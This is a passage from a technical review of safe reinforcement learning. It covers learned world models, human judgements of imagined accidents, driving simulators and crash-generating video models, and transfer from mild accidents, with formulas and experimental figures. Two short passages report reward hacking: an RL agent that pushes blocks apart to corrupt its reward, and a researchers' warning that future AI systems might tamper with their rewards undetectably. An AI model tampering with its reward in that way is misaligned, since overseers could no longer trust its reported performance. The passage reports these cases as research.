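A high weight thus removes accidents to which the model assigns almost no probability, including those that get a low probability only because the model's data are safe. A low weight allows these accidents, along with events that really are impossible, such as a robot hovering in mid-air. Reddy and colleagues found that the best weight varied by task. In Car Racing, allowing only trajectories that the world model predicted worked best. With no realism penalty, the queries looked less realistic, and some showed the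 car heading for the blank space beyond the edge of the map. An intermediate weight worked best on a task with images of handwritten digits, and the navigation task needed a weight of zero.

### What the first experiments tested

In the navigation task, the agent moves around a square and has to reach a goal region without entering a trap. It trains from the corner furthest from the trap, but in the test it starts near the trap and has to find a way around it. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two methods that asked only about trajectories the agent had carried out in training. Neither method learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. When the test started from the same corner as the training, ReQueST did no better than these methods, so its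 advantage was in places the agent would not normally go.

This result shows that an agent can learn where not to go without going there. It gives no evidence that a learned model can predict an unseen accident, because the researchers wrote this task's world model by hand. The model computed the next position as the current position plus the velocity, with some random noise. Each query contained a single step, and with λ at zero that step could end anywhere on the map, however far the agent could really move. The users were simulated by a program that already had the trap's location. In effect, the algorithm chose places on a map, and the program labeled each one as inside or outside the trap. A caretaker could give the delivery robot the same kind of information by marking the ledge on a floor plan.

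In the other two tasks, the generative model learned from data that covered what it later had to generate. The digit experiment began with labelled images of the digits 5 to 9 and tested the classifier on 0 to 4. ReQueST could generate the missing digits because Reddy and colleagues had trained the generative model on images of all ten. In Car Racing, the model learned from random driving. The low-reward queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, and the model had most likely learned what that looks like from random drives that left the road.

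Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this initial exploration may enter unsafe states. They argue that the same generative model can be reused for any number of later tasks, so the number of accidents stays fixed as the number of tasks grows. This is reasonable if the accidents are minor, such as dents in a toy car, but if a single accident is a catastrophe, later tasks cannot make up for it. Reddy and colleagues also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations by experts or on records of past failures, and a later team tried human recordings.

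### Replacing the simulated users with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests ReQueST in a three-dimensional, first-person video game, with people supplying all the data. The player collects three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opens when the player steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the player can fall off the edge.

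Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, after being told to go everywhere but avoid the edge. In those 160 person-hours they made about 15,000 recordings, from which the world model learned to predict what the player would see. Contractors spent another 10 person-hours judging imagined clips. For each clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the player approached an apple and went negative close to the edge. They judged 500 clips of random actions, then 200 clips that the reward model rated as especially good or bad.

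The resulting agent collected two apples on average. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half of its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining falls were contractors' mistakes while recording. Even a twentyfold reduction from 900 leaves about 45 falls. Rahtz and colleagues say they did little to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

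In a variant, they deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model on the rest and collected new judgements of its clips. The new agent was about as safe as the original, although its world model had been trained on no recordings of falls. This was possible because the contractors already knew that someone who walks over the edge will fall, and they gave negative scores to any position near it. The world model only had to generate views of the edge, and the safe recordings contained plenty of those.

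This works only if people can see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there is no intermediate state for a person to mark as too close. The robot might still do well by copying the usual way of carrying cups, even if it hasn't learned what happens when it lets go.

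An agent also can't keep well away from a hazard that lies on its route. In another version of the game, two red blocks stood on the way to the apples, and the distance between them determined the agent's reward. Touching them counted as unsafe because it corrupted the reward. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the attempt, and it hardly did the task. Only ReQueST's agent collected apples competently, but it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first version, especially in small arenas.

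Ideally, designers would run the finished agent in the world model and count its accidents before using it in the real environment. Rahtz and colleagues could not do this because their world models did not stay coherent for a whole attempt and did not match the game closely enough. For example, if the red blocks were out of view at the start, the model put them in arbitrary places. The first reliable test of the agent's safety was therefore in the game itself.

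### Driving inside the world model

ReQueST composes each query by repeatedly adjusting a sequence of actions, which is slow. When Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues ran it on Car Racing for *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute. The best ReQueST agent needed 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting. MoP-RL, a 2023 method, asks people to compare clips instead of labelling them. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, it keeps the same slow cycle and adds computing, because it trains an agent inside the world model to produce the clips.

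Their own method, DROPJ, has a person explore the world model instead:

1. A world model learns from recordings of real driving.
2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys, as if playing the original game, and deliberately leaves the road now and then. Ten drives of 30 seconds each were enough for Car Racing.
3. The person compares pairs of short clips from these drives. They first say whether each clip is safe, and say which they prefer only if both are. A reward model learns from the answers.
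4. The agent drives in the real environment, using the world model and the reward model to choose among 15 candidate plans every four steps.

The safety answers affect the reward model through the strength of each preference. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips. It predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

p = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training moves p towards a target. If both clips are safe and the person prefers the first, perhaps because the car gets further, the target is 0.75. p reaches it when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, about 1.1. If only the first clip is safe, the target is 1. No finite difference in reward gives p = 1, so training keeps widening the reward gap between the safe clip and the unsafe one.

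Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritize safety over performance. The proof shows that safety comparisons influence the model more during training, but it doesn't limit how often the agent will do something unsafe. When both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so the model learns to rate them equally. For the delivery robot, it would rate a wheel over the edge the same as a fall onto the people below.

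An extended version lets the person name the most serious problem in a pair of clips. The researchers tested it on a harder game with potholes and other cars, and gave each problem its own target. When they lowered the target for driving on grass from 1 to 0.98, the car hit very few potholes and no other cars, but it drove on the grass more often. This small change matters because a reward difference of 3.9 satisfies a target of 0.98, whereas no difference satisfies a target of 1. Lowering the target for collisions also made the car hit slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

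In the original game, one person answered 500 comparisons in about 66 minutes. An earlier conference paper, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues' *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, reports that the resulting agent spent less than 0.1 percent of its steps on grass in ten test drives. An agent trained without extra weight on safety comparisons spent 6.3 percent. The safer agent drove more cautiously and scored 2,097 on average, while the other scored 2,423. A standard agent with access to the game's true reward scored about 2,800.

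A second person then judged 600 comparisons that the first had also seen. When at least one clip showed danger and both people gave an answer, they disagreed only 2 percent of the time. The second person's agent also stayed off the grass. These results are encouraging, but they come from two people and one driving game. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 comparisons, partly because the world model had generated things that made no sense. The method still worked when up to about 10 percent of the answers to comparisons involving danger were wrong, but it failed above 15 percent.

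### Where the imagined accidents come from

Kazantzidis and colleagues state that DROPJ trains with no unsafe steps, whereas the standard agent spent roughly 50,000 training steps on grass. The count of zero excludes the data collected beforehand for the world model. For that, the researchers drove 600 episodes in the original game, mostly safely but sometimes unsafely on purpose. The unsafe drives stood in for the past failures that a real company might have on record.

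They made these drives because the method needs them. They advise that the recordings include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. A later section covers whether such mild accidents are a good guide to severe ones. For a true catastrophe, such as driving off a cliff, they treat the area near the cliff as the unsafe state, much as Rahtz and colleagues' contractors did with the edge.

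The need for such data follows from the two-worlds argument. A world model trained on the corridor log generates the same trajectories whether the ledge is secure or slippery. Suppose it generates a video of the robot gliding along the ledge and arriving early. A caretaker who judges only what the video shows will label it good, and so approve a false prediction. If she remembers the trolley, she will label the same video unsafe, and the robot will avoid the ledge even though its world model still predicts a safe trip. Her label then supplies information about the floor that the model lacks. So it matters a great deal whether designers ask people to judge the outcome on the screen or the risk they believe the situation carries.

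Searching harder for bad outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because a search limited to the world model's predictions can find only accidents that the model can generate. For example, the driving model Vista kept the car on the road when commanded to steer off it, so it could not have shown people what leaving the road looks like.

Lowering λ lets the algorithm generate a fall that the world model would never predict, and the reward model can learn from it to penalize falls heavily. But the robot plans with the world model, which still predicts that the wheels will hold, so the penalty never affects its plans. As with an overseer's labels, the person has to mark something the world model does predict, such as the robot's position on the ledge.

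People's knowledge is also limited. Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can recognise an unsafe state, or at least its surroundings, but they warn that future AI systems might tamper with their own rewards in ways that nobody can recognise. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could meaningfully judge behaviour in tasks with very long-term effects, such as managing public transport or planning a sequence of drug treatments. A clip of a few seconds would show little of those effects.

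### What remains of "safe during training"

These methods let the agent learn what people consider unacceptable, and let the designers correct the reward model repeatedly, without another accident. The safety of collecting data for the world model, however, depends on the hazard.

For a hazard that people can see coming, safe recordings may be enough, as they were at the edge of the arena. But the contractors did sometimes fall while recording, and those falls were deleted afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that people can record 160 hours of thorough exploration next to a real drop without an accident. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording people at work they already do, which would add no new risk. But such people have no reason to explore, so the recordings would have the same gaps as the delivery robot's log. There are also tasks that few people can do safely. The researchers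 give the example of helicopter aerobatics, where the aircraft behaves so unusually that the model would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves.

The content of the recordings may be a bigger obstacle than their number. Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained their world model on 25 drives instead of 600. The retrained model could barely generate a bend in the road, but the agent still mostly kept off the grass. With 10 drives it failed. The agent also coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but did much worse when both changed. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger.

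When a hazard gives no visible warning, the world model has to predict the accident itself. A patch of floor that is slippery only when the robot carries a heavy load looks like the rest of the floor in every safe recording, and a person who doesn't know about it will label it safe. To generate a realistic skid, the model needs either a record of a real skid or the relevant physics, which engineers may already have written into a simulator.

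## Hazards supplied by simulators

Engineers can expose an agent to a catastrophe without hurting anyone by simulating it. A physics simulator uses equations for friction, gravity and collisions to compute how objects move, so the delivery robot's world model can learn from simulated falls. The information about this hazard comes from whoever added the ledge to the simulator and measured or guessed how slippery it is.

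If the engineers assume that the ledge has as much grip as the corridor, the simulated robot never slips, and running a million episodes does not test that assumption. But they can at least find the friction value in the program and question it. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish physics simulators, which may come with stated assumptions under which they are valid, from learned simulators, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise.

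### Adding reckless driving to real recordings

Much of this work concerns cars, because real recordings contain few accidents and driving simulators already exist. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Designers choose the hazards, such as tailgating or swerving off the road.
2. The simulator generates many episodes of each, with different speeds, places and weather.
3. The designers mix these episodes with real recordings, so that the model also learns what real roads look like.
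4. They train a world model or a driving policy on the mixture.
5. They test it on real cases that were not in the training data.

Yang and colleagues built ReSim this way to fix world models that predict the car will stay safe whatever the command. In each hazardous clip, made in the open driving simulator CARLA, a competent program drives for one second and a script takes over for the next four. The script turns the wheel, forces a lane change, or disables the brakes and applies full throttle behind another car. About half of the 88,000 CARLA clips were hazardous, and the rest showed competent driving. The researchers added 85,000 clips of careful real driving with recorded paths and 4 million clips from online driving videos.

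The first second of a hazardous clip doesn't show that the car is about to swerve. A model trained on such clips without the car's path might learn that ordinary cars swerve at random. Yang and colleagues therefore always gave the model the path for CARLA clips, although they withheld it for half of the labelled real clips.

CARLA also scores every drive, with penalties for collisions, traffic-light violations, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict this score from video. To compare two paths, ReSim generates a video of each and the reward model scores the videos.

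To measure what the simulator contributed, they trained a second version without the CARLA clips. On 540 Waymo recordings, adding the clips reduced the path-following error from 1.18 to 0.86. Real footage scores 0.58, so the clips closed about half the gap. In the human comparison of hazardous commands, the version trained with the clips got more votes than either Vista or the version trained without them, both for realism and for following the command.

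The effect on decisions was smaller. Yang and colleagues took 300 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, in which one of two driving policies succeeded and the other failed. Each policy alone scored about 47 out of 100. Using ReSim to choose between them raised the score to 74.1, compared with 59.2 using Vista and 94.2 for a perfect choice. ReSim trained without simulator data scored 69.7, so the CARLA clips account for only 4.4 of the 14.9 points by which ReSim beat Vista. The scripts also cover only the car's own mistakes, so they don't teach the model what happens when another driver makes one.

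### Simulators learned from video

Programming every object and event by hand is slow, so developers also train generative models to act as simulators. Waymo (2026) describes one such model, the Waymo World Model, which is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change a scene by typing an instruction, by moving other road users, or by sending the car along a different route. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and an elephant.

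Waymo claims that the model can simulate situations its fleet has never observed, and attributes this to Genie 3's training on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light.

This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because other people have filmed tornadoes even if Waymo's cars haven't. But the model can learn from this footage what tornadoes look like, and probably much less about how a car handles in the wind. Waymo's announcement includes examples but no measurements of accuracy. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), the developers of Vista and another model, Drive-WM, similarly presented videos of unusual manoeuvres as evidence that their models could predict what would have happened. A convincing video is weak evidence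 of this, since there is no recording of the alternative to compare it with.

General video models have struggled with crashes. In *Ctrl-Crash*, Gosselin, Luo and colleagues (2025) prompted Nvidia's Cosmos for a head-on collision. In the resulting video, the back of one car rose into the air, and scraps of metal emerged from the ground and turned into another vehicle. OpenAI's Sora produced a car that changed shape as it spun. The researchers trained their own model on about 7,500 dashcam recordings of accidents. It generates a video from a first image, a crash-type label and, optionally, boxes showing where each vehicle goes. Forty students ranked its videos as more physically realistic than those of two earlier crash generators.

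Ctrl-Crash can generate several endings for the same scene, which is useful for testing. But a planner needs a prediction of whether a crash will happen, and in Ctrl-Crash the user specifies this with a label. Gosselin and colleagues also excluded scenes with visible people from the training data to avoid generating violent content, so the model cannot have learned from that data what a collision with a pedestrian looks like.

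*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether a model can predict a crash without such a label. The researchers trained what they call a neutral world model on about 7,900 clips from accident videos, most showing crashes, and a similar number of routine clips. They then gave it the view from a car half a second before each of 100 other real crashes, along with the path the car took. Its videos showed a collision in 86 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for Vista and 12 percent for GEM, another driving model. In the older models' videos, the car often left its specified path, or the other vehicle vanished. The test crashes came from the same collection as the training crashes, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of accident.

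The neutral world model also predicted collisions in 8 percent of 50 routine clips from that collection and in at most 1 percent of 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset. Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate could be too high for a planner. If one scene in 10,000 leads to a crash, a model with that rate will raise more than 100 false alarms for every crash it correctly predicts.

### Checking a simulated crash against reality

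Engineers can check how a simulator models ordinary driving by replaying a recorded trip and comparing the simulated car's position with the real car's at each moment. They have no recording of a crash that never happened, but they can still check the part before the cars touch. It consists of braking, steering and perhaps skidding, which test drivers can measure on a closed track. This part may matter most if the planner only has to avoid the collision. The part after contact matters when the planner has to choose between two bad outcomes, or when one impact leads to another.

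Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, checked what happens after contact. They reconstructed the cars' movements from generated videos and tested them against conservation laws. Momentum is mass times velocity, and a brief collision should leave the total almost unchanged. Their momentum residual is

J = |p_after − p_before| / (m₁|v₁| + m₂|v₂|)

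where p is the total momentum, and the masses m and velocities v are those of the two cars before impact. Suppose a car moving at 10 metres per second hits an identical parked car. If both then move off together at 5 metres per second, J is 0. If both stop dead, all the momentum has disappeared and J is 1.

Eight video models had average residuals between 0.68 and 0.96. The reference clips scored 0.31, which is above zero partly because reconstructing movement from video is imprecise. In one video by Google's Veo 3.1, two cars almost stopped on impact and then sped up again. Training one of the models on crashes reduced its residual from 0.89 to 0.65, still about twice the reference value.

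These figures mix two kinds of failure, since any video in which the cars never touched automatically scored 1. The benchmark only partly compares the videos with reality, because 300 of its 344 main test clips came from CARLA and 44 from real crashes. The benchmark did not include the Waymo World Model.

Chen and colleagues consider it meaningless to test models such as Ctrl-Crash in this way, because boxes that specify each vehicle's path already determine the physics. The criticism is fair when the user supplies boxes for the whole video. However, Gosselin and colleagues also tested Ctrl-Crash with boxes for only the first few frames, or with none. Those videos resembled real ones less closely, but the model had to generate most of the movement itself.

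*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a simulator to find situations in which a self-driving car would fail, then staged them with a real car on a test track. Five of eight runs were unsafe on the track too, including one collision with the test pedestrian. The simulator was therefore good at finding real problems, but its predicted distances were unreliable. In another test, the car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. Repeated runs of a single test gave closest distances from 3 to 14 metres, so even an accurate simulator would need to predict a range.

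Designers can also check a simulator against accident records. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes over 4,000 simulated crashes and near-crashes in which the mix of crash types broadly follows real crash data. The paper criticises methods that search only for a collision, because they can produce drivers who are too aggressive to be believable. Matching the mix of crash types helps designers avoid training an agent mainly on rare or impossible crashes, but it doesn't show that any particular crash unfolds correctly. A laboratory crash test could check the forces in an impact at a known speed, but not what the drivers did beforehand.

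### Randomising what the engineers do not know

When engineers are unsure of a value, they can vary it between episodes. Yang and colleagues varied the weather, the time of day and the details of each reckless manoeuvre. The same approach works for physical quantities such as friction. A car's braking distance is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, a car needs about 14 metres to stop if μ is 0.8, and 23 metres if μ is 0.5. A planner that has trained across this range should leave enough room for either. On ice with a μ of 0.1, the car needs 115 metres. If the engineers never considered ice, no amount of random variation between 0.5 and 0.8 will prepare the planner for it.

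Engineers also have to decide how often each condition occurs in the simulator. A world model receives the car's own action as an input, so adding many episodes of swerving need not make it predict swerving when the command is to drive straight. But its inputs may not show that the road is icy or that another driver is distracted. If such hidden dangers are far more common in training than on the road, the model will predict too many accidents. The many crashes in the neutral world model's training data may explain some of its false alarms.

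### Whether the training carries over

A planner can do well in a simulator by learning its quirks, so Wang and colleagues say that a model's value as a test depends on how independent it is of the system being tested. If the same simulator both trains and tests a planner, any mistake in the simulator's physics affects both training and testing, and the test won't reveal it.

*Closed-loop* tests, in which the planner's actions change what happens next, are more demanding than *open-loop* tests, which compare its proposed path with a fixed recording. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop improvements from training two planners on generated dangerous scenes. The scenes targeted the planners' weaknesses, and each included an escape route for the planner to learn. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 percent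 and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent, while ordinary driving was largely unaffected. These were benchmark tests, and the remaining collision rates would be intolerable on a road.

The same kind of training helped another planner much less. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turned ordinary recorded scenes into realistic near-collisions and added examples of how to avoid them. After training on these, the planner UniAD proposed substantially better evasive paths in open-loop tests, but it improved only modestly on an independent closed-loop benchmark, where its own driving affects what happens next.

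Researchers ran a small test of the neutral world model with a real van. They moved a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path, and a safety operator braked for it. They later gave recorded moments from six trials to the world models, which had not trained on any data from the van. For each moment, the models generated the result of driving on and of braking, and a scoring formula chose between them. Once the dummy had started to cross, the neutral model's predictions led to braking in all 30 cases, compared with 30 percent for Vista's. Before the crossing, the neutral model's only errors were three decisions to brake slightly early.

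This is encouraging evidence that a model can apply what it learned about crashes to a new camera and road. But the 30 moments came from six trials, so they are not independent tests, and neither model was driving. The neutral world model also takes about 23 seconds to generate one short video, which is far too long for a car approaching a pedestrian.

### Hazards and reactions that nobody programmed

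Critics can fairly object that a simulator omits any danger its builders didn't foresee, and that real people don't behave like simulated ones. In the training simulator described in *CRAFT* (2026), for instance, nearby road users briefly continue what they were doing, then ease off the throttle and brake, but real drivers may also swerve, freeze or speed up. In the track collision described above, the car braked and then repeatedly crept forward while the pedestrian hesitated. A simulated pedestrian who always walked at a steady pace could not have revealed that problem.

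Developers reply that they don't have to foresee every accident, because a search can find combinations they wouldn't have thought of. *CounterScene* (2026) starts with a recorded scene that ended safely, identifies the driver whose caution kept it safe, and removes that caution. In one recording, a car waits at a side road. In the altered version, it pulls out and causes a crash. *SaFeR* (2026) searches for dangerous behaviour that still looks human and leaves the tested car a way to escape, since a planner cannot learn to avoid an unavoidable crash. The drop in SparseDrive's and DiffusionDrive's collision rates shows that this kind of search can find weaknesses worth fixing.

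Like the search for imagined accidents, this search can combine only what the simulator contains. It might find that the delivery robot falls when it takes the ledge at high speed with a heavy load, but only if the simulator includes slipping and the effect of load. If the simulator is learned, the search can also exploit the model's errors, as a planner does.

Designers also need to know how much risk remains. If situation i occurs with frequency fᵢ and the agent fails in it with probability pᵢ, then

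accident rate = Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ + r

where the sum covers the situations in the simulator and r is the rate of accidents from all others. Suppose the simulated situations account for 8 accidents per million trips and r is 2. Perfect training would reduce the total from 10 to 2, which is a large improvement. But the simulator's results would be the same if r were 200.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) lists unsolved problems in testing self-driving cars, including how much risk remains, when to stop testing, and how far a simulator's inaccuracies undermine the conclusions. It compares testing on chosen scenarios with driving many miles and finds that neither is always better. Driving on real roads can expose hazards missing from the simulator, but only if the car encounters them.

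## Transfer from mild accidents, related tasks and records of harm

A simulator contains only the dangers that its builders put into it, but real accidents can involve dangers they left out. Some accidents are mild, as when a robot bumps slowly into a wall without damage, and many worse ones have already happened to someone else. An agent can learn from such accidents, the *source*, before it works in the *target*, where a failure would be a catastrophe. This helps only if the source and the target share some feature of danger.

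### What the source and the target must share

Suppose designers train a danger predictor g on accidents in the source. It uses only certain features x of the state and action, such as the robot's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and g(x) is the accident probability that it predicts from them. The agent can safely rely on g in the target if

P(catastrophe in the target | x) ≤ g(x)

for every x that it might act on. An overestimate wastes some time, but an underestimate could lead the agent into a hazard.

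The condition can fail when the target contains values of x that never occurred in the source. Suppose the delivery robot weighs 50 kilograms and practises by bumping into furniture at 0.2 metres per second. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 1 joule at that speed and 100 joules at 2 metres per second. If the glass in a cabinet breaks at 30 joules, every practice bump leaves it intact, and a predictor trained on those bumps will predict that driving into cabinets is harmless at any speed.

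It can also fail when x leaves something out. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggested recording a robot as it drops plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. If x includes a cup's shape and height but not its material, both kinds of cup have the same x, and g predicts that the porcelain one will survive the fall. Even if the material is recorded at first, training may well discard it when every cup in the data is plastic, because it never improves a prediction. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose a safe action.

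Designers can reduce both problems by using mild accidents to teach only what mild and severe accidents have in common. A robot can learn from slow bumps when it will touch the cabinet, and engineers who know about glass can supply what happens next. It can also learn from dropped plastic cups how a cup slips out of its gripper, which may be much the same for porcelain. Shared physics probably also explains why a weather model could predict strong storms in one ocean after training on those in another.

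### Learning from slow collisions

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) used this division in an early experiment with real robots. The robot learned from experience how likely a collision was, while the researchers specified how bad it would be at each speed. They wanted the robot to move slowly while it was uncertain and speed up as it learned, so that its first collisions would be gentle.

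Several neural networks predict from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements whether the robot will hit something. Each network learns from a different random resample of the data, and the method also switches off some of its units at random. The networks therefore tend to disagree about unfamiliar scenes. If m is the average of their raw outputs and σ is the standard deviation, the cautious collision probability is

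P = L(m + λσ), where L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

L converts any number into a probability, and λ sets how much weight disagreement gets. The planner then adds a collision cost to the cost of the task:

collision cost = P × c × v²

where v is the speed and c is a constant that the designers choose.

Suppose m is −3. If the networks agree perfectly, P is about 0.05. If σ is 2 and λ is 1, P rises to about 0.27, and the robot would have to divide its speed by 2.4 to keep the collision cost the same. The formula adds the uncertainty before converting to a probability because L maps all large negative numbers to probabilities close to zero. Networks with raw outputs of −6 and −12 disagree strongly, but the disagreement would almost vanish after the conversion.

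In simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) learning to fly past a cylinder collided at lower speeds during training when its cost function included uncertainty. To test whether general caution explained this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty with a constant. Small constants didn't improve safety, and a large one improved it only by making the drone much worse at its task. Increasing the parameter c didn't make training safer either.

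The results on real robots were more modest. The uncertainty term substantially reduced a quadrotor's collisions, but the quadrotor approached its target speed more slowly. A human pilot took over before impending crashes, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. A small radio-controlled car, which the researchers allowed to crash, had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than a version that ignored uncertainty. After training, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70 percent of runs. The researchers ran each version of the car experiment only twice, so the 13 percent figure is rough.

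Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on its uncertainty estimates. If these are too optimistic, the robot may fail catastrophically, and if they are too pessimistic, it stays too cautious indefinitely. The penalty formula includes the robot's speed but not what the robot hits, so it penalizes touching a wall as much as touching a person at the top of a staircase. Some accidents also have no mild version. For example, the delivery robot falls the full height of the ledge even if it rolls off slowly.

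### Practising on related tasks

Kahn and colleagues' robots learned about collisions in the same environment where they had to avoid them, so they began with little or no relevant experience. Three other methods give the agent data on accidents beforehand. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) trains the agent on many variants of a task. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains it on an easier version of the task. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) records deliberate failures in the target environment.

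| Method | Accidents it learns from | What carries over | Accidents in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious Adaptation, Zhang and colleagues | Failures in simulated variants of the task | World models and a catastrophe predictor | Far fewer than other methods with the widest car; a failure in nearly every attempt with the longest pole |
| Safety critic, Srinivasan and colleagues | Failures in an easier simulated version | A predictor of future failure and a starting policy | Falls about 1% of the time in a navigation task and 5% for a walking robot |
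| Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues | Deliberate failures in the target environment | A predictor of future failure and a policy for escaping danger | 2 to 20 times more successes per failure than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more on a real robot |

*Cautious Adaptation* imitates a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly until she knows how it handles. In one experiment, the agent practised turning a corner in simulated cars between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide. It never observed the width, so its world models learned to predict a range of outcomes for each action. In the target, the planner scores each sequence of actions A as

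R(A) − λ · g(A)

where R(A) is the predicted reward. For each imagined step, the algorithm finds the proportion of models that predict a catastrophe, and g(A) is the sum of these proportions. If one model in five predicts a catastrophe at some step, g(A) increases by 0.2. With a large enough λ, this can be enough to change the plan, whereas a single alarm made no difference under MBHI's thresholds. The agent also keeps training its models on new data from the target.

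Zhang and colleagues then tested cars up to 0.20 units wide, twice the largest width in training. With the widest car, the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every attempt. The cautious agent collided much less often and was the only one to complete the turn. It drove more slowly, took the corner wide, and sometimes backed up before finishing. In another experiment, agents had to balance a pole on a cart, with poles up to 0.8 units long in training and 2.5 in the target. There the cautious agent mostly delayed the failure. A slow, wide turn is safer for a car of any width, but pole balancing may have no equally general precaution.

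The designers' labels of catastrophic states also mattered. A version without them tried to avoid low rewards instead, by scoring each plan on the worse half of its predicted outcomes. On a simulated running robot with a disabled joint, where the catastrophe was the robot's head touching the ground, this version earned a reward of about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version with labels.

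Srinivasan and colleagues transfer a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance of a future failure after a given action. Its estimate Q is 1 for a failed state. For any other state s and action a,

Q(s, a) = γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of distant failures. In the target, the agent rejects any action with an estimate above a threshold ε. If it finds no acceptable action, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

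The paper's default settings are γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. A failure that is certain to happen in k steps has Q = 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.12 for six steps and 0.08 for seven. The agent would therefore accept an action that made failure certain in seven steps. These settings suit a walking robot that can quickly regain its balance, but not a heavy vehicle that takes much longer to stop.

The walking robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about a third as often as a robot without the critic. In the navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It took the longer way with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2, so designers can adjust how much risk it accepts. In a third task, a simulated hand rotated a cube. It dropped the cube less often than with the other methods, but was worse at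 rotating it than an unconstrained agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk of failure stays below ε throughout learning in the target, but only under assumptions that exclude most of the difficulty. The critic must be perfectly accurate, and its training data must cover every state and action the agent will encounter in the target. Each action must also either never lead directly to a failure state or do so with a probability above ε. A ledge with a fall rate of one in 100,000 violates this last assumption for any useful ε. The researchers say the assumptions don't apply to their experiments and leave the critic's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs for future work.

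*Recovery RL* collects its accidents in the target environment, so it doesn't have to transfer what it learns to an unfamiliar one. For its navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various parts of the environment and sent it towards the nearest obstacle. They used recordings of these runs to train a safety critic and a *recovery policy*, which tries to reduce the critic's estimate of danger. An ordinary policy then learns the task. Whenever it proposes an action that the critic rates as too dangerous, the recovery policy acts instead.

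In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. The method worked well with recordings of only 1,000 steps, although the main experiments used 20,000. It did much worse without recordings. In the physical experiment, a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot used for research, learned from camera images to reach a point without touching plastic obstacles.

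These experiments measure success as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of failures plus one, which indicates little about the absolute danger. An agent with 99 successes and 9 failures scores 10, and so does one with 999 successes and 99 failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks the recovery policy was usually already in control when a failure occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. They suggest that the robot could call a person at that point, which would help only if the person could respond in time.

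*Recovery RL* would require somebody to drive the delivery robot off the ledge repeatedly. With the other two methods, the robot could fall from a simulated ledge or a low platform instead, but the designers would have to assume that its wheels slip there as they do on the real ledge. None of the three methods eliminated accidents in the target. Even a fall rate of 1 percent means about ten falls in 1,000 attempts.

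### Warnings from a few stored examples

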